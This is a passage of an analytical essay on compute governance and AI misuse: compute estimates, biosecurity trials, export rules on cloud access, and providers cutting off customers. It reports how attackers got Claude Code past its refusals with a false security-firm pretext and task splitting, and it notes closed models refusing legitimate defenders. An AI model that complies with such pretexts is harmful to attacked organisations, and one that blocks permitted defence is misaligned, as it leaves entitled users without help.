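A rough calculation supports this for the Brexit accounts. At the top of Puri's range, before the tenfold widening, they would publish 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. With a 30-billion-parameter model, that requires:

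10^7 × 2 × (30 × 10^9) = 6 × 10^17 FLOP

The gaming card would finish in just over two days. The compute is about one 17-millionth of the European threshold for systemic risk.

Could governments simply lower their limits? Puri compared the campaigns with five ordinary workloads and concluded that every one of them needed more compute than any of the campaigns. The study's own tables do not support so strong a claim. The range for the Brexit accounts comes from the settings in the study, without the tenfold widening:

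| Activity | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Transcribing calls for a 20-seat call centre, 8 hours | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Screening e-mail for 1,000 employees, 8 hours | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Brexit accounts, whole campaign | 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 |
| Recognising objects from a self-driving car, 4 hours | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Training a recommendation system once | 10^18 to 10^19 |

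The e-mail figure is also wrong. A thousand employees who each receive 100 messages of 100 tokens would receive 10 million tokens, not the paper's 800,000, but the corrected estimate only reaches about the bottom of the range for the Brexit accounts. The figures still show that the harmful and ordinary workloads overlap, which is enough for Puri's policy conclusion. A limit low enough to stop the Brexit accounts would also restrict university laboratories and ordinary businesses.

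The study is less informative about whether the campaigns would succeed. Puri considered only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and concedes that nobody has fully proven that models of this size are good enough, though Hackenburg and colleagues, whom Puri cites, found in 2025 that models with as few as 7 billion parameters could be as politically persuasive as many larger ones. But a count of posts does not show that anyone changed their vote. The e-mail simulation also assumes that the attackers already control company e-mail accounts, which AI compute alone would not give them. Real campaigns would also need social media accounts and ways to receive money, which may be harder to get than a graphics card.

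### Time to prepare

Supporters of compute governance can accept all this and still argue that the lag is useful. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) finds that better algorithms and chips let more people afford any given capability, but also let the developers with the most compute get further than before. The largest developers will therefore probably discover a dangerous capability first, and governments that know who they are can use that lead to build defences. AISI similarly argues that defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix security weaknesses before hackers get the same abilities without safeguards.

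This works only if the defence is in place before the lag ends. Three to six months may be long enough for a software company to patch a flaw that an AI system has found, but its customers still have to install the fix, and a hospital or factory with old equipment may take years. The problem looks worse in biology. Puri suggests that designing and releasing a pathogen with AI may be much easier than producing and distributing a vaccine, even if public institutions have far more compute than the attacker.

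Defenders also need permission to use the best models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese trade-press report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, gives an example. When Hugging Face came under attack, it tried to use closed frontier models for its defence, but their guardrails blocked the requests, so it used an open-weight GLM model instead. Closed developers could avoid such failures by approving defenders in advance. Until they do, their months-long lead over open-weight models may help their own security teams more than anyone else's.

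Compute governance might also lengthen the lag by keeping chips from companies that publish their weights. The largest and best open-weight models come almost entirely from China, according to the same report. American export controls already apply to Chinese developers, but the gap on hacking tasks narrowed while those controls were in force. The gap might have narrowed further without the controls, but its narrowing despite them makes it risky to plan on a long and stable lead.

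### Harms that need scale and harms that do not

Another reply is that the worst misuse needs so much inference that it would remain visible even if the model were freely available. Puri partly agrees, citing drone swarms and mass surveillance as cases where more compute means more harm.

A government that wanted a 30-billion-parameter model to read 1,000 tokens a day from each of 50 million people would need to process 5 × 10^10 tokens per day, which takes 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At the chip speed that Sastry and colleagues assume, this would keep about 120 Nvidia H100s busy. A private company would probably have to rent or buy the chips from a supplier who could ask how they would be used. But 120 chips are far fewer than a frontier developer uses for training, and a government could put them in a building it already owns.

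The amount of compute needed also shrinks over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. Competition accounts for part of that fall, so the compute required may not drop as fast. If it did drop as fast, the same surveillance would need only 12 to 24 chips a year later.

Hacking needs even less. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each run of its long simulated attack. At advertised prices, that many tokens would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. No cloud provider would notice a bill that small. A hundred attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost about $4,600.

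Some harms might need only a few useful answers. The gaming card could generate a thousand answers of a thousand tokens each in less than six hours. Limiting compute is not a practical way to prevent this kind of misuse, so the danger depends on whether the answers help someone do what they otherwise could not.

The best evidence on this for biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that together resemble the steps needed to build a virus from genetic material. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. The main outcome was completion of the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2 per cent of the group with language models achieved, compared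 with 6.6 per cent of the other group. The difference was not statistically significant.

This is evidence against the idea that the models of mid-2025 could turn a novice into a capable virologist. But so few people finished, four in one group and five in the other, that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that help from a model made success about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62. The trial also did not test trained scientists, who might benefit more because they already have the practical skills. Epoch estimates that open-weight models caught up with the best general models of mid-2025 well before the end of 2026. People who think the danger is growing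 can therefore accept the result and still want the trial repeated with newer models.

### The dispute of July 2026

The release of Kimi K3 on 16 July started a public argument about these questions. Within a week, according to @IT, the White House sharpened its accusations that Chinese companies were illicitly distilling American models, and hinted at sanctions and at banning American companies from using Chinese models.

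Twenty-five companies and groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, quickly objected. On 24 July they published an open letter against a crackdown. The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (NVIDIA, 2026), begins with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, who gave up tight control over their code and created software that most of the internet, much of industry and the American military now depend on. The signatories apply the same reasoning to AI. They want the United States judged by whether it builds an open ecosystem that reaches every sector, not by a single frontier model.

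In the copy published by Microsoft, the signatories also address distillation. They accept that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models "raise legitimate concerns", but they want governments to respond with targeted legal and commercial rules rather than restrict techniques that much of the field uses. They count reducing risk among the benefits of open-weight AI.

Anthropic takes the other side and did not sign the letter. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first either, but both added their names the next day, and 235 companies had signed by that weekend. @IT reports that Anthropic has consistently argued that open-weight models lack adequate guardrails and that people could misuse them for cyberattacks and in biotechnology. Some critics reply that building a biological or nuclear weapon is far harder in practice than attacking software. The trial by Hong and colleagues partly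 supports this reply for novices. The reply doesn't address cyberattacks, though, and RedMonk accepts in its analysis that AI could bring the cost of writing malware close to zero.

Each side has money at stake. Shepard (2026) notes in *Fortune* that wider adoption of open-weight models could increase sales of Nvidia's chips. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* says the closed-model companies missing from the initial signatories would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed anyway, so commercial interest does not predict every company's position.

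The two sides mostly disagree about whether misuse or concentrated power is the worse danger, the conflict that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung identified. AISI's point about permanence favours caution, because a mistaken release, unlike a mistaken delay, cannot be undone. Open weights spread access more evenly than power. A citizen with a gaming card and a company with 100,000 chips can run the same published model, but the company can run far more copies and may have a better model that it hasn't published.

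The letter's preference for targeted rules is easier to defend for distillation than for misuse. A court can make a company pay for breaking a contract, whereas a person who misuses a downloaded model may be anonymous, in another country, or caught only after doing the damage. That is a reason to test a model before its developer publishes the weights, when the developer is still identifiable and, in Europe and some American states, may already have duties under the threshold laws.

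### Restraints outside compute

Many harmful plans also require other resources that someone can guard. Someone building a pathogen needs biological material and a laboratory, whatever model they use. Puri recommends identifying and protecting the materials and data that different attacks require.

DNA-synthesis screening is the best-developed example. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialised companies, some of which compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and toxins and check who the customer is. If an order looks suspicious, the company can ask what the DNA is for and refuse to make it. The check works equally well whether the customer used a frontier model, an open model on a gaming card, or a textbook.

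Screening also has gaps. Many large suppliers voluntarily follow a common screening protocol, but where no law requires screening, a competitor can skip it. AI can also make dangerous sequences harder to recognise. *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools* (Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) used AI tools to redesign proteins of concern and found that existing screening software missed many of the new versions. After the developers updated the software, it caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work, though missing even 3 per cent is worrying when the possible harm is an epidemic.

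Screening DNA orders is better than compute governance in most relevant respects. The overseer sees the dangerous order itself, rather than a computation that might have many purposes, and can stop it before anyone is hurt. This power is also hard to abuse, since control over DNA orders would not help anyone run an economy or an army. The main weakness of screening is that it covers only biology.

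Fraud can be blocked at the point of payment, even if nobody knows whether AI wrote the message. A bank can delay an unusual transfer, and an employee can phone a colleague on a known number before paying an invoice that arrived by email. Automated detectors may also help, although Puri warns that many firms lack the money and staff to install them. Watermarks, which mark a model's output as AI-generated, are less promising because a person who controls the software can usually switch them off.

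A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as Evo 2's developers did with viral genomes. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. Models trained without text related to biological threats resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than ordinary refusal training withstands. They could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it in the prompt. Filtering holds up better than most safeguards once a model's weights are published, but only if the developer chooses to do it.

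Political manipulation is the hardest of these cases to restrain by means other than compute controls, because it consists of ordinary speech and needs no laboratory or bank transfer. The main bottleneck is social media accounts, which platforms can verify or remove. Stricter verification would make it harder to run a network of 13,000 false accounts, the number in the Brexit case that Puri used. It would also give a few platform owners, and any government able to pressure them, more control over who may speak anonymously.

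## Customer checks by cloud providers

Someone who needs several hundred data-centre chips usually rents them, unlike someone who uses their own gaming card. The company that owns the chips can ask for the customer's name, take payment and later switch the machines off. Cloud providers can use this relationship to check who controls large amounts of compute.

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require cloud providers to check customers who use more than a certain amount of compute, with duties modelled on those of banks. A bank has to establish who is opening an account, find out who really owns a company that opens one, watch for unusual transactions and report suspicious ones to the government. Cloud providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. The government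 would keep adjusting the compute threshold so that the scheme applied only to developers of frontier models.

Egan and Heim thought customer checks had advantages over export controls on chips. A provider can limit how much compute a customer rents and withdraw it at any time, whereas a government has little control over a chip once it has been exported. The checks would also close a loophole that often let Chinese companies rent advanced chips they could not legally buy.

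The banking precedent offers only limited encouragement. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1 per cent of the world's illicit money. That figure leaves out criminals whom the checks deterred, but banks also have an easier task than cloud providers because they can see the transfer itself. A cloud provider can see that a customer has used 200 chips for a week, but has to rely on the customer to say what they were used for.

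### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles that a provider could play with this limited view. As a securer, the provider protects models and data centres from theft and attack. As a record keeper, it stores information about large customers that officials may need later. As a verifier, it checks what customers say about their work, such as a claim that a training run stayed below a legal threshold. As an enforcer, it limits or ends access for customers who break the rules.

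Most of this relies on information that providers already collect. Besides the records of chip use and network traffic that help them tell training from inference, they have the name and address on the account and know how the customer pays. The bill also puts a ceiling on the amount of compute:

maximum compute = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second

A customer who rents 1,000 Nvidia H100s for 30 days uses 720,000 chip-hours. An H100 can perform at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second at the precision common in training, so the customer cannot have used more than 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The true figure is probably less than half that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The provider can therefore rule out a training run of 10^25 FLOP on those machines without inspecting the customer's code.

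A cloud provider normally does not see a customer's code, data or model. Contracts forbid it to look, and hospitals and banks would take their business elsewhere if it did. Some newer chips, including the H100, can also keep a customer's data encrypted during processing, which would stop even a provider that wanted to look. Heim, Fist and colleagues accept this limit and focus on the type and size of a computation. Those facts help enforce a compute threshold, but they do not reveal the purpose of the work.

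### A proposal aimed at hackers

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed to make customer checks compulsory. The proposal grew out of an old cybercrime problem, in which foreign hackers rent American servers briefly, attack American networks from them and vanish before investigators can find out who paid. In January 2021 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to deal with this problem. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a second concern, foreign customers who train large models on American machines.

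Under the proposal, American cloud providers and the foreign companies that resell their services would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and record the customer's name, address, source of payment, e-mail address, telephone number and internet addresses. These rules would have applied to any amount of compute, including free trials. Providers would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer's purchase could allow it to train a large model with abilities useful for malicious hacking.

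The department took comments until 29 April 2024. It had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and does not seem to have issued one since. The revocation removed the legal basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks still had one in the 2021 order, which remained in force, but the department stopped pursuing them.

This made misuse harder to limit, because a check with no minimum would have covered small customers, including most criminals. But the check required providers to verify only foreigners, so a hacker with a stolen American identity could have tried to pass as a domestic customer.

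### The rule of November 2026

BIS (2026) presented its interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", as a way to stop foreign companies from getting around chip export controls by renting the same chips in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese companies. The rule is part of the rivalry between the United States and China, but it is also the most demanding customer check that any government has attached to AI chips.

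A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to a restricted company. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 24 countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

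TPP stands for total processing performance. BIS takes a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second and multiplies it by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers:

TPP ≈ 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The aggregate is the sum of all the chips' TPP, so 12 million TPP is about 750 H100s, or roughly 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts "linked" data centres together if they share resources and workloads as one system. A customer therefore cannot stay under the limit by taking 400 H100s in each of two linked data centres.

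The duty also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Norway buys 2,000 H100s for European customers and a year later rents half of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. Whoever has the chips then needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved and even if that operator had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already served restricted companies on this scale must hold a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that a pending application is not enough.

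#### Parents, customers and customers' customers

Much of the rule tries to deal with contracts that may conceal who benefits. The headquarters test applies to the ultimate parent, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Dublin. Suppliers also have to consider what the customer does with the compute. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the preamble, which extends the requirement to customers from unrestricted countries if they are training models for a restricted company, taking part in such training, or "providing SI models to" such a company. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) A British start-up that used 1,000 H100s in Norway to train a model for a Chinese bank would therefore bring the data centre under the rule.

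All this depends on what the supplier knows, and a supplier might prefer to know little. American export law already treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The new rule also requires the supplier, before shipping, to ask the foreign data centre how it checks its customers and whether restricted persons own or control any of them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, and the supplier needs a licence unless it resolves the doubt first.

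This presumption may be the most useful part of the rule for designing customer checks. A data centre that keeps poor records may be unable to buy chips, and it has almost no other suppliers because so few companies make advanced chips. In an ordinary reporting scheme, a careless provider just has less to report. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects data centres to rewrite their contracts to get information about their customers' customers. Katten advises them to add rights to audit, suspend and terminate.

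However, the answers do not automatically reach the government. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says suppliers are expected to obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks, which BIS would see mainly when it investigates or when someone applies for a licence. Egan and Heim wanted officials to have early warning of unusual projects, but this rule leaves the information spread across the files of hundreds of private companies.

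#### Exemptions and weak points

The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos on a social network. A data centre may provide restricted companies with any amount of compute for these systems alone, as long as it reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption does not cover systems that generate text, images, software or anything else new. The rule relies here on a stated purpose that a provider would struggle to confirm. Katten also notes that the exemption conflicts with the preamble, under which operators serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days.

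American ownership does not exempt anyone from the customer check. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) finds no exception for foreign data centres that American companies run. American ownership does exempt a buyer from a separate part of the rule, which requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The exporter must still report those sales each month.

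A larger gap seems to be rentals within the United States. The licence requirement applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it would apparently not apply if a restricted company rented 1,000 H100s in Virginia. The abandoned 2024 proposal would have covered such customers.

The rule may also be vulnerable to challenge in court. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was outside its export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It then supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it power over cloud access. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has the authority to impose the whole rule without the bill. The parts that govern the use of chips already installed abroad look most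 vulnerable, since they come closest to regulating a service.

The rule requires a licence for existing arrangements that involve a "significant volume of compute power", but it does not define that phrase. It is also unclear whether a data centre must add together the compute it provides to unrelated restricted customers. Nobody knows how strictly BIS will enforce the rule, because the first deadline has not yet passed.

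### How much compute is 12 million TPP?

At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 750 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. The time they need for 10^24 FLOP is:

10^24 / (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 million seconds ≈ 39 days

(At the lower efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assume, it would be about 53 days.) The model with 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would take three and a half months. Reaching the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take more than a year, and reaching the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten. So the licence trigger applies to customers much smaller than the developers covered by the threshold laws. It is also low compared with earlier export rules. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS has since repealed, let a single buyer in many countries receive chips totalling 26.9 million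 TPP a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

It is still far above what most misuse requires:

| Activity | H100s | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running Amazon's Ergo on one server | 8 | 127,000 | 0.01 |
| Training a biological model with 10^23 FLOP in 40 days | 100 | 1.6 million | 0.13 |
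| Reading 1,000 tokens a day from each of 50 million people | 120 | 1.9 million | 0.16 |
| Licence trigger | about 750 | 12 million | 1 |
| Yearly allowance per buyer in the 2025 rule | 1,700 | 26.9 million | 2.2 |
| A frontier developer's cluster | 20,000 | 317 million | 26 |

A small criminal group that rented a server to run the best American open-weight model would use about one hundredth of the compute that triggers a licence requirement. Even surveillance of a medium-sized country would use a sixth of that amount.

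Another difficulty is that TPP measures speed but not duration. A customer who rented 700 H100s for a year would stay below the threshold but could perform almost 9 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train the 30-billion-parameter model three times. Counting chip-hours, as providers already do for billing, would be a better way to detect training runs. A customer could also rent 700 chips from each of two unconnected providers, and neither would know about the other rental. Training one model across both sites would be awkward, but running many copies of a finished model would be easy. Detecting such a customer would require someone to combine both providers' records, and the November rule does not assign anyone to do this.

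BIS could lower the threshold for checks, but a threshold of a single server would cover thousands of university departments, start-ups and hobbyists. The checks would then have to be cheap and automatic, which makes them easier to fool. Criminals also rent servers under other people's names without forging anything. In 2024, the security company Sysdig described attackers using stolen cloud credentials to run language models, which could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. In such cases, the provider's records identify the victim rather than the attacker.

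### Espionage through ordinary accounts

In the best-documented case of a serious attack with a commercial AI model, the attackers rented no chips. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign*, about a group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into a handful of them.

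Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. Claude did the rest, which Anthropic estimates was 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It searched networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. The operators got past its refusals by claiming to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. Claude sometimes hindered them by inventing passwords that did not work, but it otherwise did roughly what they intended, so misuse of this kind would persist even if alignment were easy.

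What would checks on rented chips have shown? Claude runs in data centres whose chips Anthropic buys or rents, so the customer on the provider's books was Anthropic, a large American company with a well-known business. The attackers' requests were lost among those of millions of other users. Suppose, generously, that the campaign used a billion tokens and that the model had 100 billion active parameters, a figure that Anthropic has not published:

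10^9 × 2 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^20 FLOP

The 750 H100s at the licence trigger could do that arithmetic in about eleven minutes. The group's other tools were mostly standard programs for testing network security, which run on any cheap server, so nothing in its use of hardware would have drawn attention.

The November rule would probably not have changed this, although it also covers companies that provide models to restricted companies from data centres abroad. GTG-1002's use was far below the trigger. It also isn't clear that a hacking group counts as a company with a headquarters, and whoever opened the accounts probably didn't name a Chinese ministry as the parent.

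Account monitoring did expose the campaign. Anthropic could read the requests and Claude's replies, and in mid-September 2025 it noticed a pattern that no single request had revealed. It investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, warned the organisations affected and informed the authorities. But the monitoring caught the attackers only after they had got into some of their targets. Outsiders also have to rely largely on Anthropic's description of the campaign, because the company published none of the technical traces that other security researchers would need to check it.

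Identity checks might have helped at this level. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the accounts presumably concealed who was behind them. A model provider could require proof from anyone who claims to be testing a client's network. A real security firm has a registered address, a history and clients who can confirm the contract, so this requirement would have made the attackers' cover story harder to maintain. But the provider would have to read its customers' work and decide which of them to believe, and that power raises other problems.

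A group trying to escape such scrutiny could also rent one server and run an open-weight model on it. The model would be somewhat less capable, since AISI found open-weight models several months behind on hacking, but nobody would read the group's requests. The cloud provider would see eight busy chips and modest traffic.

### Who can be caught

Customer checks therefore work best against someone who needs hundreds of chips, has to rent them, and can't easily hide who they are. Fraudsters don't need that many chips. Governments and large companies often own their data centres, so no provider is there to check them. For the same reason, the checks are a poor defence against people at the top of an AI company. The remaining targets are mostly organisations, such as a surveillance contractor working for a government under embargo, a firm that trains hacking tools and sells them to anyone who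 pays, or a wealthy extremist movement.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, is an example of the last type. It had money, trained scientists and front companies through which it bought chemicals and laboratory equipment. A similar group today might want to train its own biological model, and an ownership check could connect the front company to the cult. It is less certain that anyone would have acted on that connection, since Aum was a legally registered religious organisation for most of the time it was preparing its attacks. Rules based on where customers are headquartered would not have singled it out either. The November rule, for example, would require a licence for a Chinese car maker that rents 1,000 chips abroad to improve its parking software, but not for a Japanese cult that rents the same number.

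A check designed to catch misuse would set a lower compute threshold for biology, as Biden's order did, and ask every customer above it what the compute is for. Providers could rarely confirm the answers. But even a false written answer has some value, as in banking, because prosecutors may find it easier to prove that a customer lied about a training run than that the customer was planning an attack.

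## Cloud and model companies as gatekeepers

Customer checks leave a private company to decide whom to serve. The company may turn away a criminal, but it can use the same power against a competitor or a customer whose politics its executives dislike. Oversight that relies on a few large suppliers could therefore reduce misuse while making those suppliers more powerful. In 2025 and 2026 Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI each moved to cut off a customer, or a whole class of customers, although no compute law required it.

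### Microsoft and Israeli military intelligence

According to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025), the *Guardian* and two partner publications reported in August 2025 that an Israeli military surveillance agency was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The agency was allegedly using it to store phone calls intercepted through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) hired the law firm Covington & Burling to review the allegations and noted that its standard terms prohibit such use.

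On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Smith, the company's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the decision was based on a long-standing policy against providing technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country.

A customer check would have added little here, because Microsoft already knew who the customer was. It did not know what the customer was doing, because it had promised not to look at customers' content. The reviewers instead searched Microsoft's financial records, documents and messages. They found evidence of storage in the Netherlands and use of AI services, which supported parts of the *Guardian*'s report. Smith acknowledged that the *Guardian* had sources with information Microsoft could not access.

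Microsoft made the decision itself. Smith wrote that the company had reviewed it with the Israeli defence ministry, but mentioned no outside body to which the ministry could appeal. "Microsoft is not a government or a country," he told employees, and like any company it chooses what to sell and to whom. Microsoft seems to have been enforcing a policy against a serious harm, since it gave up business and hindered no competitor. Pressure from the press and its own staff may also have influenced the decision.

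The refusal probably did not end the surveillance. According to a *Guardian* excerpt published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit appears to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, several weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment. A joint refusal by all the large providers would have been more effective, but would also have given a handful of companies a veto over a state's computing.

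### Anthropic and Chinese ownership

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China and some other countries using Claude to companies controlled from those countries, wherever they operate. Under Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), this includes any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* reports that the extended ban took effect immediately and also covered customers who reached Claude through another company's cloud.

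Anthropic justified the ban partly on security grounds, because Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. It also gave a partly commercial reason, that Chinese-owned customers could distil Claude and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" in the United States and allied countries, which include Anthropic itself. Its stated aims therefore included hindering competitors as well as preventing harm. The Decoder puts the cost of the ban in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and reports that an Anthropic executive expected to lose some business to competitors. Short-term sales therefore cannot explain the ban, but a company might accept such a loss to slow future rivals. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly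 advocated technological sanctions on China, a position consistent with the ban.

Anthropic's rule has no minimum amount of use, so it applies to small customers that the American chip rule of November 2026 does not cover. But it excludes customers based on ownership rather than conduct. It cuts off a Chinese-owned shop in Singapore that only wants help with bookkeeping, and it may not stop a spy who lies about ownership. Less than a month after announcing the rule, Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 espionage campaign by monitoring accounts.

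A banned customer can request a review through a form. Anthropic's listed reasons for bans include creating an account from an unsupported location, so a customer could use the form to argue that Anthropic got the facts wrong. It is less clear how anyone could challenge the ownership rule itself, or its application to a complicated case. Suppose a Chinese company owns 80 per cent of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a London start-up. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company 48 per cent of the start-up, but it controls a majority at each step. The announcement does not explain how to count indirect ownership, though Anthropic could probably exclude the start-up under the broader wording about control.

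### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a programming tool that offers models from several companies. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would withhold its upcoming model, Astra. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after Cursor changed owners.

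OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives distrust as the reason for the decision. Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. xAI did so by using OpenAI's models to generate training data, which Musk called standard in the industry, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*. OpenAI also cited its new responsibility to ensure that customers used Astra within its terms.

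These were real grounds, but OpenAI also had a commercial interest. SpaceX develops the rival Grok models, and OpenAI sells its own programming tool, Codex. The market-research firm IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) says the withdrawal turned access to models into "a competitive instrument" that strengthened Codex. However, programmers could have continued to use OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly, an option OpenAI would have had reason to block if it were determined to drive users away.

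Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, responded that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said OpenAI's models served only about 5 per cent of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Anthropic promised Cursor more Claude capacity on the day OpenAI announced the cutoff. Having several suppliers protected Cursor better than the law did. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that European rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider cuts them off.

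Cursor's only visible way to appeal was to negotiate, and it worked. OpenAI let the November deadline pass without cutting access. On 2 December it announced an agreement that kept its models in the tool, now renamed Grok Build, and added Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the agreement strengthened protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their output. Neither company disclosed the financial terms (The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*), so outsiders cannot tell whether better safeguards or more money settled the dispute.

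Anthropic has also limited rivals' access to its models. AI Central reports that Anthropic restricted access for Windsurf, another programming tool, in June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly considering buying it. Two months later, Anthropic cut off OpenAI after discovering that OpenAI's employees had used Claude for internal benchmarking before a major launch. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to build competing AI systems with its models.

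### Customers who cannot negotiate

Few customers have the resources of SpaceX or a defence ministry. Tom's Hardware reported that in April 2026 Anthropic cut off a company with more than 60 accounts, and that the company could appeal only through a web form. Anthropic later restored the accounts. The only apparent explanation for the cutoff was a false positive, probably from an automated system.

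The contract gives such a customer little protection. ConductAtlas' *Service Termination and Suspension Rights*, a summary of Anthropic's terms for programmers, explains that Anthropic can end access immediately if it believes a customer has broken the terms, or with 30 days' notice for any reason. Anthropic's commercial terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas (2026), exclude liability for losses that a suspension causes, so a company that lost a week's work to a mistaken suspension would probably get no compensation.

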